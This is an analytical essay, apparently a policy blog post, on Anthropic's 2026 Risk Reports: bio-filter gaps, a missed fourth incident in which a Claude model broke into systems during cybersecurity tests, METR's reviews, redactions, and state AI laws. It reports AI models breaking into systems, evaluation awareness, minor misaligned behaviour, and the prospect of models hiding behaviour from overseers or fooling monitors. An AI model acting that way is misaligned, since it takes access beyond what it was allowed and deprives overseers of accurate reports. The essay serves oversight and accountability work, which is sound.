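Anthropic's official answer was "not crossed" both times, so a reader who looked only at those answers could miss that its view of the models had changed a great deal.

The new wording is defensible. Saving an expert team a month of reading is significant help, but the team might have succeeded anyway, whereas a model that replaces a rare specialist could let a group attempt something previously beyond it. thezvi accepts replacing specialists as the main scenario but worries about considering no others. His worry seems justified, because Anthropic's own threat model in February included teams with expert backing. Such a team might gain most from working faster or avoiding dead ends, even if the model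 could not replace any of its experts.

The wording on automated research also became more detailed. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the August threshold is twice the pace of progress before AI began to accelerate research.

Whether a company has reached the threshold can depend on the baseline it uses. Suppose a company improved its models by 10 points a year before AI sped up its research, by 15 points a year at the time of one report, and by 20 at the time of the next. Progress is now twice as fast as the original pace, which meets the threshold, but only a third faster than at the previous report. If the company updated its baseline with every report, its research could keep accelerating for years without reaching the threshold.

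thezvi doesn't object to every relaxation of a rule, because a company that can never relax its rules will avoid strict ones. He wants a much higher bar for changes, especially when a model is about to cross the line. A simple safeguard would be to apply both the old and the new wording in the first report after a change. Anthropic came close to this for novel weapons, because its admission about significant help lets readers apply the old wording themselves.

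### The missing biological filters

Anthropic first deployed models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025, but the classifiers did not run on any traffic through its contractor platforms until April 2026. The Next Web and Clubic both report that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

The cause was a software setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so dangerous requests produced no alerts. Staff who relied on alerts would have seen the same thing whether or not anyone had misused these platforms.

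Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic found that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the poorly resourced attackers in its threat model for known weapons. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. According to The Next Web, a role in red-teaming (deliberately trying to get a model to misbehave) would have been enough.

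Clubic reports that Anthropic discovered the gap after publishing its February report, but neither outlet explains how. The gap is easy to confuse with a second failure on the same platforms, which Anthropic learned about from an outside tip in April. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that gives software access to a model, and used models outside their assigned work. They had this access for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview with no blocking by biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had taken model weights or customer data. Both problems ended in April, so investigating one may have exposed the other, but that is a guess.

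With no logs, Anthropic had to go back to the raw conversations. It had Claude Sonnet 5 examine every message that people had sent during the eleven months and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, which Anthropic sorted as follows:

| Source | Flagged transcripts | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not reported |
| Contractors' deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
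| Other contractor conversations | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have been useful for both harmless and harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

This is good evidence against obvious, widespread misuse, but weaker evidence against a careful attacker, who would have had the best cover in red-teaming, where dangerous questions are part of the job. Staff read only 30 of those 378 transcripts. If 20 of the 378 had come from someone using the job as cover, a random sample of 30 would have missed all 20 about 18% of the time. Even reading every transcript might not have revealed an attacker, because a genuine tester can ask the same questions. An attacker could also have split a project into innocent-looking questions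 that Sonnet 5 would not flag.

Anthropic raised its rating even though it found no misuse, because a risk rating also covers what could have happened, and in February it had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. It also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems existed, and finding one safeguard missing after eleven months is a reason to trust its descriptions of the others less.

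At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it was building controls to stop employees accidentally running AI agents with weaker protections. It described these as part of its response to the cybersecurity incidents, but they address the same kind of mistake, a setting that removes a safeguard without anyone noticing. It would be equally useful to send a harmless test request that the filter should block through every platform each day, so that staff would know within a day if it wasn't blocked.

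### The fourth cybersecurity incident

Anthropic soon had to correct another of its statements. On 30 July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the three break-ins by Claude models that the company had found by searching its own records.

Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic used an agentic search, in which an AI agent does the searching, because there were so many transcripts and the company wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access.

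Anthropic noticed the missing set in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. When it scanned that set, it found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. It disclosed the incident on 9 September. Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* says the company had by then hired METR to investigate the incidents.

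In a congressional letter, the Office of Rep. Casar and others had already asked which models, test types and dates the original scan covered, and whether Anthropic could affirm that there were only three incidents. A company that reads every transcript on its list correctly can still miss incidents if the list is incomplete. The February report had a similar fault, because its list of places where people might misuse Claude left out the contractor platforms.

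Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. They included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities, as well as many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, records of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and logs from agents working for other agents. The search had two stages:

1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%.
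2. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million.

The wider search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This makes another large incident less likely, but finding four known cases is a modest test. A search with only a 70% chance of catching any given incident would still catch all four 24% of the time. All four also happened in tests built by the same outside partner with the same mistaken internet connection, and a different kind of incident might be harder to spot. Anthropic could check this by planting varied, realistic examples in the records and counting how many the search finds.

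About a month after the January incident, Anthropic rated the sabotage risk from its models "very low but not negligible", in a report that focused on Opus 4.6. Its authors did not know about the incident, which was one of the most relevant events. The rating may still have been reasonable, because Anthropic had told the model in the incident that it was in a simulation without internet access.

### A correction log

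Anthropic already lists small corrections at the front of some documents. A day after publishing the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026), it removed a quotation that had come from Opus 4.6 and updated an outside group's findings. The card's list of corrections also includes two typos in model names. Such a list shows what Anthropic changed and when, but not how it found each error or whether the error affected its assessment of risk.

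A correction log for risk reports should include both, and should run from one report to the next. Three entries might look like this:

| Earlier claim | Correction | Time until public correction | How the error came to light | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk from known weapons is very low (February 2026) | Filters were off on contractor platforms | About six months | Unclear | February rating raised to low |
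| Three incidents in cybersecurity tests (30 July) | A fourth happened in January | 41 days | Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR | To be decided |
| Testers attacked the system that monitors Mythos Preview (7 April) | They attacked one key component | Three days | Unclear | None |

The log should give how long a problem went unnoticed separately from how long the company took to fix it. Anthropic responded to the stolen API key in 90 minutes, but the access had been open for weeks. The filters on the contractor platforms had been off for about nine months when Anthropic published its February report, and they stayed off for roughly two more.

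Readers could also check whether the corrections tend to raise or lower the estimated risk. If a team's mistakes were equally likely to overstate and understate the risk, there would be about a one in 1,000 chance that ten corrections in a row would all raise the estimate. A run like that would suggest that the team tends to be too optimistic, but it wouldn't prove it, because a team that searches mainly for missed dangers will mostly find mistakes that understated the risk.

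Predictions would make the record easier to score. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability a team gave and o is 1 if the prediction came true and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a team that always answers 50% gets 0.25. Suppose a team had given a 95% probability that every filter in its report was running on every platform. When that turned out to be false, the team would have scored 0.90. A team that had said 60% would have scored 0.36. One prediction is too few to judge by, but after several reports, readers could tell whether a team's confidence was justified.

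The number of corrections alone is a poor measure of a team, because using it would reward companies that never check. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about failures in its own safeguards, and Anthropic says it disclosed its failures partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps. thezvi had expected mistakes at least as bad as the ones in the August report, but was surprised that Anthropic chose to reveal them all. A fair score would credit a team for errors it finds and discloses itself, and penalize it most for errors that outsiders find first.

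## How reviewers test the report

A company can try to catch errors in its report before outsiders do by asking someone who didn't write it to argue against it. Anthropic has asked its own staff, one of its models and the nonprofit METR to do this.

### Review inside the company

Anthropic's 2025 pilot report came with a critique by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger on behalf of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team, a separate group from the authors. According to Bowman, the lead author, the team had all the same information as the authors, checked the facts and did its own analysis of many of the results. It disputed some of the framing but agreed that the risk was very low. Anthropic also let the team read the passages cut from the public version and asked it whether the cuts were appropriate.

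Internal reviewers can open the training records and question the engineer who ran a test. They may also know which claims their colleagues privately doubt. But their employer would like a reassuring result, and they tend to share the authors' assumptions. Anthropic published the February report before it learned that filters were missing from its contractor platforms, so evidently nobody who read the draft had thought to check them.

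Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the criticisms from this team and from METR, and they substantially revised their threat models. The exercise also supported changes to how Anthropic trains its models, intended to make a model's written reasoning reflect more faithfully what it is doing. This is good evidence that the exercise affected more than the document's wording. But Bowman and colleagues credit the drafting as well as the reviews, so it is unclear how much the reviewers contributed. They also left open some disagreements that more time might have settled, because they preferred publishing to waiting for a consensus.

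Anthropic published the internal team's critique, but its current policy doesn't require publishing staff feedback on a Risk Report, so outsiders may not learn what the staff thought.

### Claude as a reviewer

For the August 2026 report, Anthropic also tried using a Claude model as an internal reviewer. It gave the model access to internal records and had it criticise a draft of the section on misalignment. The report devotes about two pages to the review.

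A model is well suited to some of this work, such as comparing every figure in a very long report with the record it came from, which few people would have the patience to do. It might catch a missing survey answer that someone had counted as a "no". Staff can check such objections against the record, so it hardly matters whether they trust the model.

Claude's failure to object is much weaker evidence. The section it reviewed argues that Claude models are unlikely to be able to hide dangerous behaviour from the people overseeing them. A favourable review is mildly reassuring if that is true but worthless if it is false, because the reviewer may then be able to hide things too. The review therefore can't support this claim, which is the most important one. Even an honest model might overlook what Anthropic's staff overlook, because Anthropic trained it and supplied the records it read.

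Anthropic recommends in its risk policy that once AI systems can automate large research teams, analyses of threats from AI should meet "very high evidentiary standards" and consider whether the systems have manipulated the evidence. It notes that AI systems may by then be doing much of the research that risk assessments depend on.

Anthropic could measure how well Claude reviews a report by planting errors in it. If staff put 20 false statements into a copy of the draft and Claude found 16, leadership would learn that Claude catches about 80% of errors like these. The test would show little about whether Claude reports every error it finds, because a model that conceals one particular fact could still report all 20 planted errors.

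### METR's first two reviews

Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its 2025 pilot report, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Bowman adds that METR could request information directly from many parts of the company. METR checked the facts and disagreed on some details, but accepted that the risk was very low.

METR and the internal team both worked with the authors through several rounds of revision. This probably improved the report, but it also made the reviews harder to interpret. If a reviewer finds ten faults and the authors fix eight before publication, readers see a report with two faults and can't tell how reliable the company's work was before the review. The reviewer may also go easier on a text it helped improve.

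METR avoided part of this problem when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. It published separate reviews of the version it received on 11 February and a revised version of 3 March, and recommended that people read the first. The differences between the versions show how Anthropic responded, and METR expected the public report to change in line with the second.

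Anthropic gave METR (2026) good access. It shared five passages it had withheld from the public and a draft of an internal review, and it answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR also had its own evidence, including its measurement of how long a task the model could complete and preliminary results from unreleased tests.

METR's main disagreement was about how often Anthropic's alignment assessment would notice a real problem. METR thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. It also knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It recommended deeper study of evaluation awareness and of misaligned reasoning that a model obscures.

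Even a few minor misses help show how much an assessment overlooks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic finds 20 kinds of misbehaviour and outsiders, working separately, find 10, including 6 that Anthropic also found. Anthropic's assessment then seems to catch about 60% of what there is to find. If its 20 finds are 60% of the total, the total is about 33. The two groups found 24 between them, which leaves about nine undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both groups will tend to find the most conspicuous behaviour. Biologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, and a company could use this method whenever it has two independent assessments of one model.

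### May 2026: a conclusion without enough evidence

METR's next review covered the part of the February Risk Report in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR also used non-public material, some of it from an earlier review. It agreed that the risk was very low but concluded that Anthropic had not shown this.

METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report, including the flawed staff survey. It accepted the rating because more evidence had appeared since the model's release. METR's own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research in key domains, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one of them.

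The absence of public reports is better evidence in some domains than in others. A customer that had used Opus 4.6 to automate drug discovery would have had good reasons to announce it, but an AI company that had automated its own research might prefer to keep quiet. For AI research, METR's tests are therefore stronger evidence than the absence of public reports.

The argument matters even if the rating was correct. One reason is that Anthropic will use the same method on the next model. A survey too coarse to detect a moderate risk would have produced the same reassuring result for a somewhat more capable model, and Anthropic might have kept reporting "very low" risk after that stopped being true.

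In Anthropic's defence, people who work with a model every day know things about it that are hard to put in a report, so the authors may have had better reasons for their rating than the ones they wrote down. But a director or an outside reader can't check unwritten reasons, and staff who are used to a model may not notice how quickly it is improving.

Anthropic responded by preparing changes to the report, and METR updated its review to assess the expected changes. The updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey would remain uninformative even if Anthropic corrected the miscounted answer in the text.

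METR also recommended using evidence that would give earlier warning of progress. In August, Anthropic relied more on CoBench and on trends in model capability, which is consistent with this advice. But its older tests had saturated by then, so it might have made the same change anyway.

METR's review appeared on 8 May, a month after Anthropic published its analysis of the much more capable Mythos Preview. Leadership could use METR's criticisms to improve the next report, but the verdict on Opus 4.6 came too late to help with the company's most pressing decisions.

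### October 2026: a review that Anthropic could have blocked

METR published two reviews of the August report. In the one on misalignment, dated 20 October, Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the text. Anthropic redacted nothing. After hearing from the company, METR made small changes to the wording and methodology but not to its conclusions.

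METR worked only from the internal version of the report, so it could test whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence but couldn't check the evidence itself. If Anthropic had wrongly stated that a monitoring system covered every internal model, METR would have had no way to find out. According to thezvi's summary, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

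A veto can mislead readers even if a company seldom uses it. Suppose a company commissions ten reviews, three of them harshly critical, and blocks two of the three. The public sees eight reviews, one of them harsh, and would put the rate of serious criticism at 12.5% when it was 30%. A reviewer who knows about the veto might also soften a criticism to get the rest of the review published.

Nothing suggests that this happened in October, and Anthropic has let METR publish unflattering conclusions before and since. METR's disclosure also lets readers take the veto into account, but only for reviews that are published. A simple remedy would be for the contract to let the reviewer announce that the company had blocked a review.

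### November 2026: eleven weeks of evidence

METR investigated much more deeply for its review of the section on automated research. It worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, where it had data on training, computing power and unreleased models and interviewed staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the access had limits but was greater than METR expected.

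METR published the review on 5 November, together with a longer report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. METR agreed that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, which Anthropic had denied in August.

The threshold in Anthropic's policy has two routes. Models cross it if they could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. They also cross it if two conditions hold together:

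- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at double the rate it would otherwise expect, and at double the fastest rate it has sustained without significant help from AI.
- It is plausible that the automation of research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years of ordinary progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, at the doubled rate it grows 81-fold (9 × 9).

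METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 on tasks with clear goals, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test results, the increase since October 2025 was 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. On those figures, AI contributed 0.8 of the extra 1.0, so progress without it would have been 1.2 times as fast as before.

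The second condition therefore looks easier to meet than the first. The interval for the rate of progress extends well below and well above 2, and the result depends on the baseline. METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the right baseline were 20% higher, the 1.9-fold increase would shrink to about 1.6. METR also noted that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it could overstate the real improvement.

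With evidence like this, METR and Anthropic could both be right. METR wrote that it was plausible the threshold had been crossed, but under the policy the threshold is met only if Anthropic determines that it is. METR could also draw on later evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that finished training in July, in August to September, and in September to October. The last two didn't exist on the August report's coverage date, so Anthropic's answer may have been reasonable given what it knew then. In May, evidence that emerged after the report had favoured Anthropic.

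METR researcher Ajeya Cotra went further. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes her as writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have "already been crossed". This was her own reading of her colleagues' report, and she was describing the situation in November, not July.

METR could accept a low rating for catastrophic risk and still think the threshold had been crossed, because the threshold is only a warning. Anthropic's researchers were still directing the work and using models mainly as assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. For an executive, the low rating suggests that the July models could stay in use, while a crossed threshold suggests that safeguards for their successors have become urgent.

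### What deep access added

Anyone could plot the scores of Anthropic's public models, but the result would be ambiguous because, as thezvi points out, those scores fit a single jump with the Mythos models followed by progress at the old rate. Adding the unreleased models rules out that explanation and shows a steeper trend. The difference matters for planning because a company can adjust to a single jump and return to its old schedule, whereas a steeper trend leaves it less time before every later threshold.

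According to thezvi, METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. This makes the finding a little more credible, since people are less likely to talk themselves into a result they didn't expect. Infobae writes that METR considered informal Slack polls of employees very weak evidence. In those polls, employees reported being about 12 times as productive with the latest internal model as without AI.

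METR found no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation, and it wasn't confident in this conclusion.

Readers can't examine most of the evidence behind these findings. Anthropic could redact non-public information from both documents, though METR could still disclose any redactions and say whether a finding depended significantly on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Rodriguez writes that this included most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

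ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the response of Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the acceleration would be commercially damaging and show other developers how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would produce an analysis within weeks that would cover where the company stood against its own policy.

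His argument about other developers has some merit. If a particular way of using AI has nearly doubled a company's progress, publishing the details could spread the acceleration that METR was worried about. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, so outsiders can't tell which motive led to a given redaction. A second outside organisation could read the full version under the same confidentiality terms and publish only whether it agreed with METR. Readers would still have to rely on others' judgement, but from two organisations instead of one, and rival developers would learn nothing they could copy.

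### Reading a report and investigating a company

A reviewer who works from a company's report starts with the questions the company chose. The reviewer can point out that a conclusion doesn't follow or that an obvious danger is missing, but is unlikely to discover that a safeguard the report describes has been off for months. An investigator can check this by asking for the logs. A request for records can be useful even before the investigator reads them. Anthropic's fourth cybersecurity incident was discovered while staff were assembling transcripts for METR.

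METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) started from METR's own questions. It assessed the risk of rogue deployments, roughly AI agents operating within a company but beyond its control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and METR assessed all four over the same period, from 16 February to 16 March. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions.

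Companies are easier to compare when one investigator examines them all over the same period. If Anthropic rates its own risk "low" and another company rates its own "moderate", their risks may differ, or they may just use the words differently. METR can apply the same standard to both. It can also examine companies that don't publish their own reports.

The pilot also drew on practical tests. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing part of the monitoring of its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. METR (2026) nevertheless judged that disabling or fooling the monitors would be very hard for the models of the time. Testing let the researcher try to disprove the claim that "our monitoring is effective", rather than only judge how well it was argued, as a reviewer of a text would. METR's *Updates* lists a similar test in October, in which one employee each from METR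 and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring and also found weaknesses.

Investigations take longer, so their results may describe models that a company has already replaced. METR published the Frontier Risk Report on 19 May, about two months after its assessment window closed. Investigators also hold secrets that others would like to steal. METR disclosed two security incidents this year. In one, attackers took a key that gave access to public models. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information, but a company deciding whether to share unreleased results will reasonably ask about them.

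Reading the report is still worthwhile for a reviewer with deep access, because leadership and the public rely on the company's written argument. A bad argument that reaches a true conclusion can mislead them next time, as METR's May review showed. Review is probably most useful when the reviewer can test the company's reasoning against its own data, as METR did with Anthropic in November.

Anthropic has since committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, as part of CEO Dario Amodei's September call to slow the pace of AI development. McCandlish described METR's eleven weeks as separate from this plan but a good illustration of why it was a good idea. Jurkovic and colleagues noted that they had less access than Anthropic's announcement about independent evaluators described, and expected METR's future work to be on different terms.

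An embedded evaluator could follow a decision as it happens and raise concerns before a model goes into use, which would address the delay that weakened the May review. But evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for a year may adopt the staff's assumptions, and they will not want to lose access that took months to arrange. Their independence therefore depends largely on whether the company can remove them and whether they can publish an objection without permission. Rotating evaluators every year or so would help, although each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works.

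### When Anthropic has to seek review

Anthropic's policy describes outside review as an experiment. At a minimum, the company must have at least one outside organisation complete a full review if a Risk Report covers "highly capable" models and is significantly redacted. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated research. A report is significantly redacted if someone who read only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether its conclusions were right.

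The policy handles the second condition well. The RSO, the CEO, the board and the LTBT can each judge that a report is significantly redacted. At least 200 employees also see the full version and can complain if the public version leaves out too much.

The first condition makes outside review compulsory only once Anthropic concludes that its models have crossed the threshold, which is the judgment that most needs checking. In August, Anthropic decided that they had not, so this condition did not require a review. METR then found it plausible that they had. If Anthropic had not invited METR, the policy would not have required anyone outside the company to examine Anthropic's claim.

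Anthropic also has reasons to prefer a "no". It plans to have several safeguards in place for models beyond the threshold, including central records of all critical AI development (targeted for 1 January 2027). If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it has promised to delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. The person who decides whether a review takes place therefore shouldn't be someone these consequences would affect, though none of this shows that Anthropic slanted its answer in August.

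The LTBT may request a public or private review of any Risk Report or section, so a review need not depend on Anthropic's own estimate. According to thezvi, the LTBT had not requested one for the August report, and he thought it should at least do so next time. A better rule would require a review whenever Anthropic's estimate came close to the threshold. For example, the company could commission one once its measured rate of progress reached 1.5 times the baseline, before it had to judge whether a figure like 1.9 meets a threshold of double.

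When the rule does apply, the reviewers together see every section, with redactions only where the law prohibits disclosure or Anthropic would otherwise lose a legal right. They must assess whether the report contains enough information, how sound its reasoning is, where they disagree with it, and what would reduce the risk further. They must also judge whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable and whether any affect a disagreement. Anthropic may not restrict what they publish, including criticism of how it treated them, except to protect confidential information. The October veto would break this rule, so METR had weaker protection in a voluntary review than it would have had in a compulsory one.

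### How quickly reviewers can respond

Anthropic must send the report to reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the LTBT, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving it. METR's reviews so far suggest that the 30-day target is ambitious. The table counts days from the date of the draft or publication that METR reviewed, because the date METR received the final text isn't always public.

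| Review | Starting date | Published | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 pilot | 20 August 2025 (main draft) | 28 October 2025 | 69 |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report | 11 February 2026 (first version) | 12 March 2026 | 29 |
| February report, automated research | February 2026 (publication) | 8 May 2026 | At least 69 |
| August report, misalignment | 14 August 2026 (publication) | 20 October 2026 | 67 |
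| August report, automated research | 14 August 2026 (publication) | 5 November 2026 | 83 |

Only the Opus 4.6 review took less than 30 days. The slowest review was the most informative, which makes a strict deadline hard to defend. Reviewers could assess the reasoning in a short review within 30 days, and a longer investigation could follow, as long as the short review made clear which facts they had accepted without checking.

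A more serious problem is that reviewers receive the report after the CEO and RSO have approved it, and possibly up to a week after it goes to the board and the LTBT. Anthropic usually seeks some outside comments on drafts, but a full review can influence only later decisions. The company says it will try to have reviews completed before the board and the LTBT see the report, and may eventually require this. Completing them before the CEO and RSO approve the report would be better still. That would add about a month, so Anthropic could limit the requirement to decisions it can't easily reverse, such as releasing a much more capable model.

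### Who may review, and who pays

Anthropic requires reviewers to have experience testing for dangerous capabilities and an incentive to be candid. The reviewing organisation, the people who conduct the review and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people and their superiors also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Anthropic must consult its board about the choice of reviewer and get approval from its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

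The LTBT's approval is the best of these protections, because executives can't simply hire a friendly reviewer. The rules on personal ties don't cover close friends or former colleagues, who are likely to be common in a small field. The policy's example of a reviewer to avoid is a team whose success depends "entirely" on work with Anthropic and similar companies. Read literally, that wouldn't rule out a firm that earned 80% of its income from them.

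The policy doesn't specify who should pay for a review. METR takes no money for assessing risk, according to its *Featured Research*, although companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and let it use them for free. It doesn't appear to need their money, since in August it announced about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months.

Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on the companies for data on unreleased models and could lose that access by being too harsh. METR also publicly supported responsible scaling policies when the first ones appeared in September 2023, so it has some intellectual stake in the approach behind these reports. Its blunt verdict in May suggests that it is willing to displease Anthropic. Even so, a longer appointment would be safer than a new invitation for each report.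 If the LTBT appointed a reviewer for three years and only the LTBT could end the arrangement, Anthropic's executives could not replace the reviewer after a critical review.

METR's list of reviews includes none of the sections on chemical and biological weapons, even though Anthropic corrected its February rating for known weapons because of the missing filters. The policy lets Anthropic divide a report among reviewers with different expertise, so it could ask a biosecurity organisation to review those sections and keep METR for the rest. A biology specialist might not know to ask whether a filter runs on every platform, so someone would still have to check that the safeguards in the report are switched on.

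## What is published and what governments receive

Anthropic prepares several documents from a single assessment. An outside reviewer may see parts of a Risk Report that the public can't, and a government may receive a different document.

| Reader | What they receive | What Anthropic may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| At least 200 employees | The full report | Nothing |
| Other regular-clearance staff | A nearly complete report | A few highly sensitive details |
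| External reviewers, in a full review | The sections they are reviewing | Only what the law forbids it to share, or what would cost it a legal right |
| The public | A redacted report | Trade secrets, dangerous details and other sensitive material |
| Regulators | Separate documents based on legal definitions | Depends on the law |

Until July 2026, Anthropic had committed to giving the unredacted report to all its regular-clearance staff. It then narrowed the commitment to at least 200 people because some facts are important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so 200 people would be about 4% of its staff.

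Giving the full report to fewer people lowers the chance of a leak, but it also leaves fewer employees who can object if the public version omits too much, and Anthropic relies on them to do so. The policy doesn't specify how Anthropic chooses the 200 readers. If most of them were model researchers, they might not notice a mistake about a contractor platform, for example.

### What Anthropic may redact

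Anthropic's policy lists four reasons for redacting material: to meet legal obligations such as export controls and contracts, to protect intellectual property, to withhold information that someone could use to cause harm, and to protect people's privacy. The list isn't exhaustive, so it doesn't limit Anthropic much. Under a firmer rule added in July, the company must disclose the existence of every redaction in the public version. It also aims to justify each one briefly, but warns that the justification will often be "very high-level".

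In its 2025 pilot, Anthropic redacted commercial secrets only if the public benefit didn't justify revealing them. It used the same test in a later report under the third version of its policy. The current list doesn't include this stricter test, although Anthropic asks external reviewers to judge whether its redactions strike a reasonable balance. If a report gets no full external review, nobody outside the company has to make that judgement.

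A report counts as "significantly redacted" if the public version omits information that a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important, and readers can't meaningfully judge the report's conclusions without it. The definition doesn't depend on how much text Anthropic removes, so omitting one number could meet it even when omitting thirty pages of technical detail would not.

Suppose the public version reads, "Our monitoring caught [redacted] of 200 planted sabotage attempts, so we consider the risk low." A reader can see that Anthropic tested 200 attempts and that its conclusion depends on the result, but not whether the monitoring caught 190 attempts or 90. They may still be able to judge the risk rating if other evidence supports it. Otherwise, the report is significantly redacted. Anthropic could often avoid this by giving a range. "More than 180" would probably help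 an attacker very little, but would let a researcher do most of the analysis.

### The missing appendix

The contents page of Anthropic's February report lists item 7.7 only as "[Appendix redacted]". The item comes between an appendix on levels of protection and another on the security of model weights. Readers can only guess from its position that it might also be about security.

Public readers can still go through the reasons for each rating and check whether any step depends on the unpublished appendix. The rating for automated research, for example, relied heavily on the staff survey, and Anthropic published enough about the survey for anyone to raise METR's objections to its sample size and coarse question. METR also tries to indicate where its conclusions draw on non-public evidence, which helps readers tell which of its criticisms they can check.

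The public can't tell whether the appendix contains evidence against a rating, so they have to trust the employees and reviewers who have read it. Redactions also can only cover what the authors wrote down. February's redactions didn't cover the missing biological filters, because Anthropic didn't yet know about them.

### What the law requires

Governments have begun to require some of this information, and California was the first US state to do so. Its governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law puts its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

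These companies must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk. They must also publish a transparency report before releasing a new or substantially modified model. This report includes the results of their risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that a system card with the required information can serve as the report.

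Under California's *SB 53*, companies must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they give the office in writing.

The European Union's Code of Practice is formally voluntary, but a company can sign it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. A company that follows the Code gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers a model's risks acceptable. New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law but has a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

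| | California: SB 53 | EU: Code of Practice | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main triggers | Internal use, a new or modified model, a critical incident | A model's release, a material change in its risk, a serious incident | A safety incident; companies must also publish a safety framework |
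| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services, and the public for released models | AI Office | An office in the Department of Financial Services, and the public |
| Timing | Summaries every three months by default; incidents within 15 days | At release, with a check every six months | Incidents within 72 hours |
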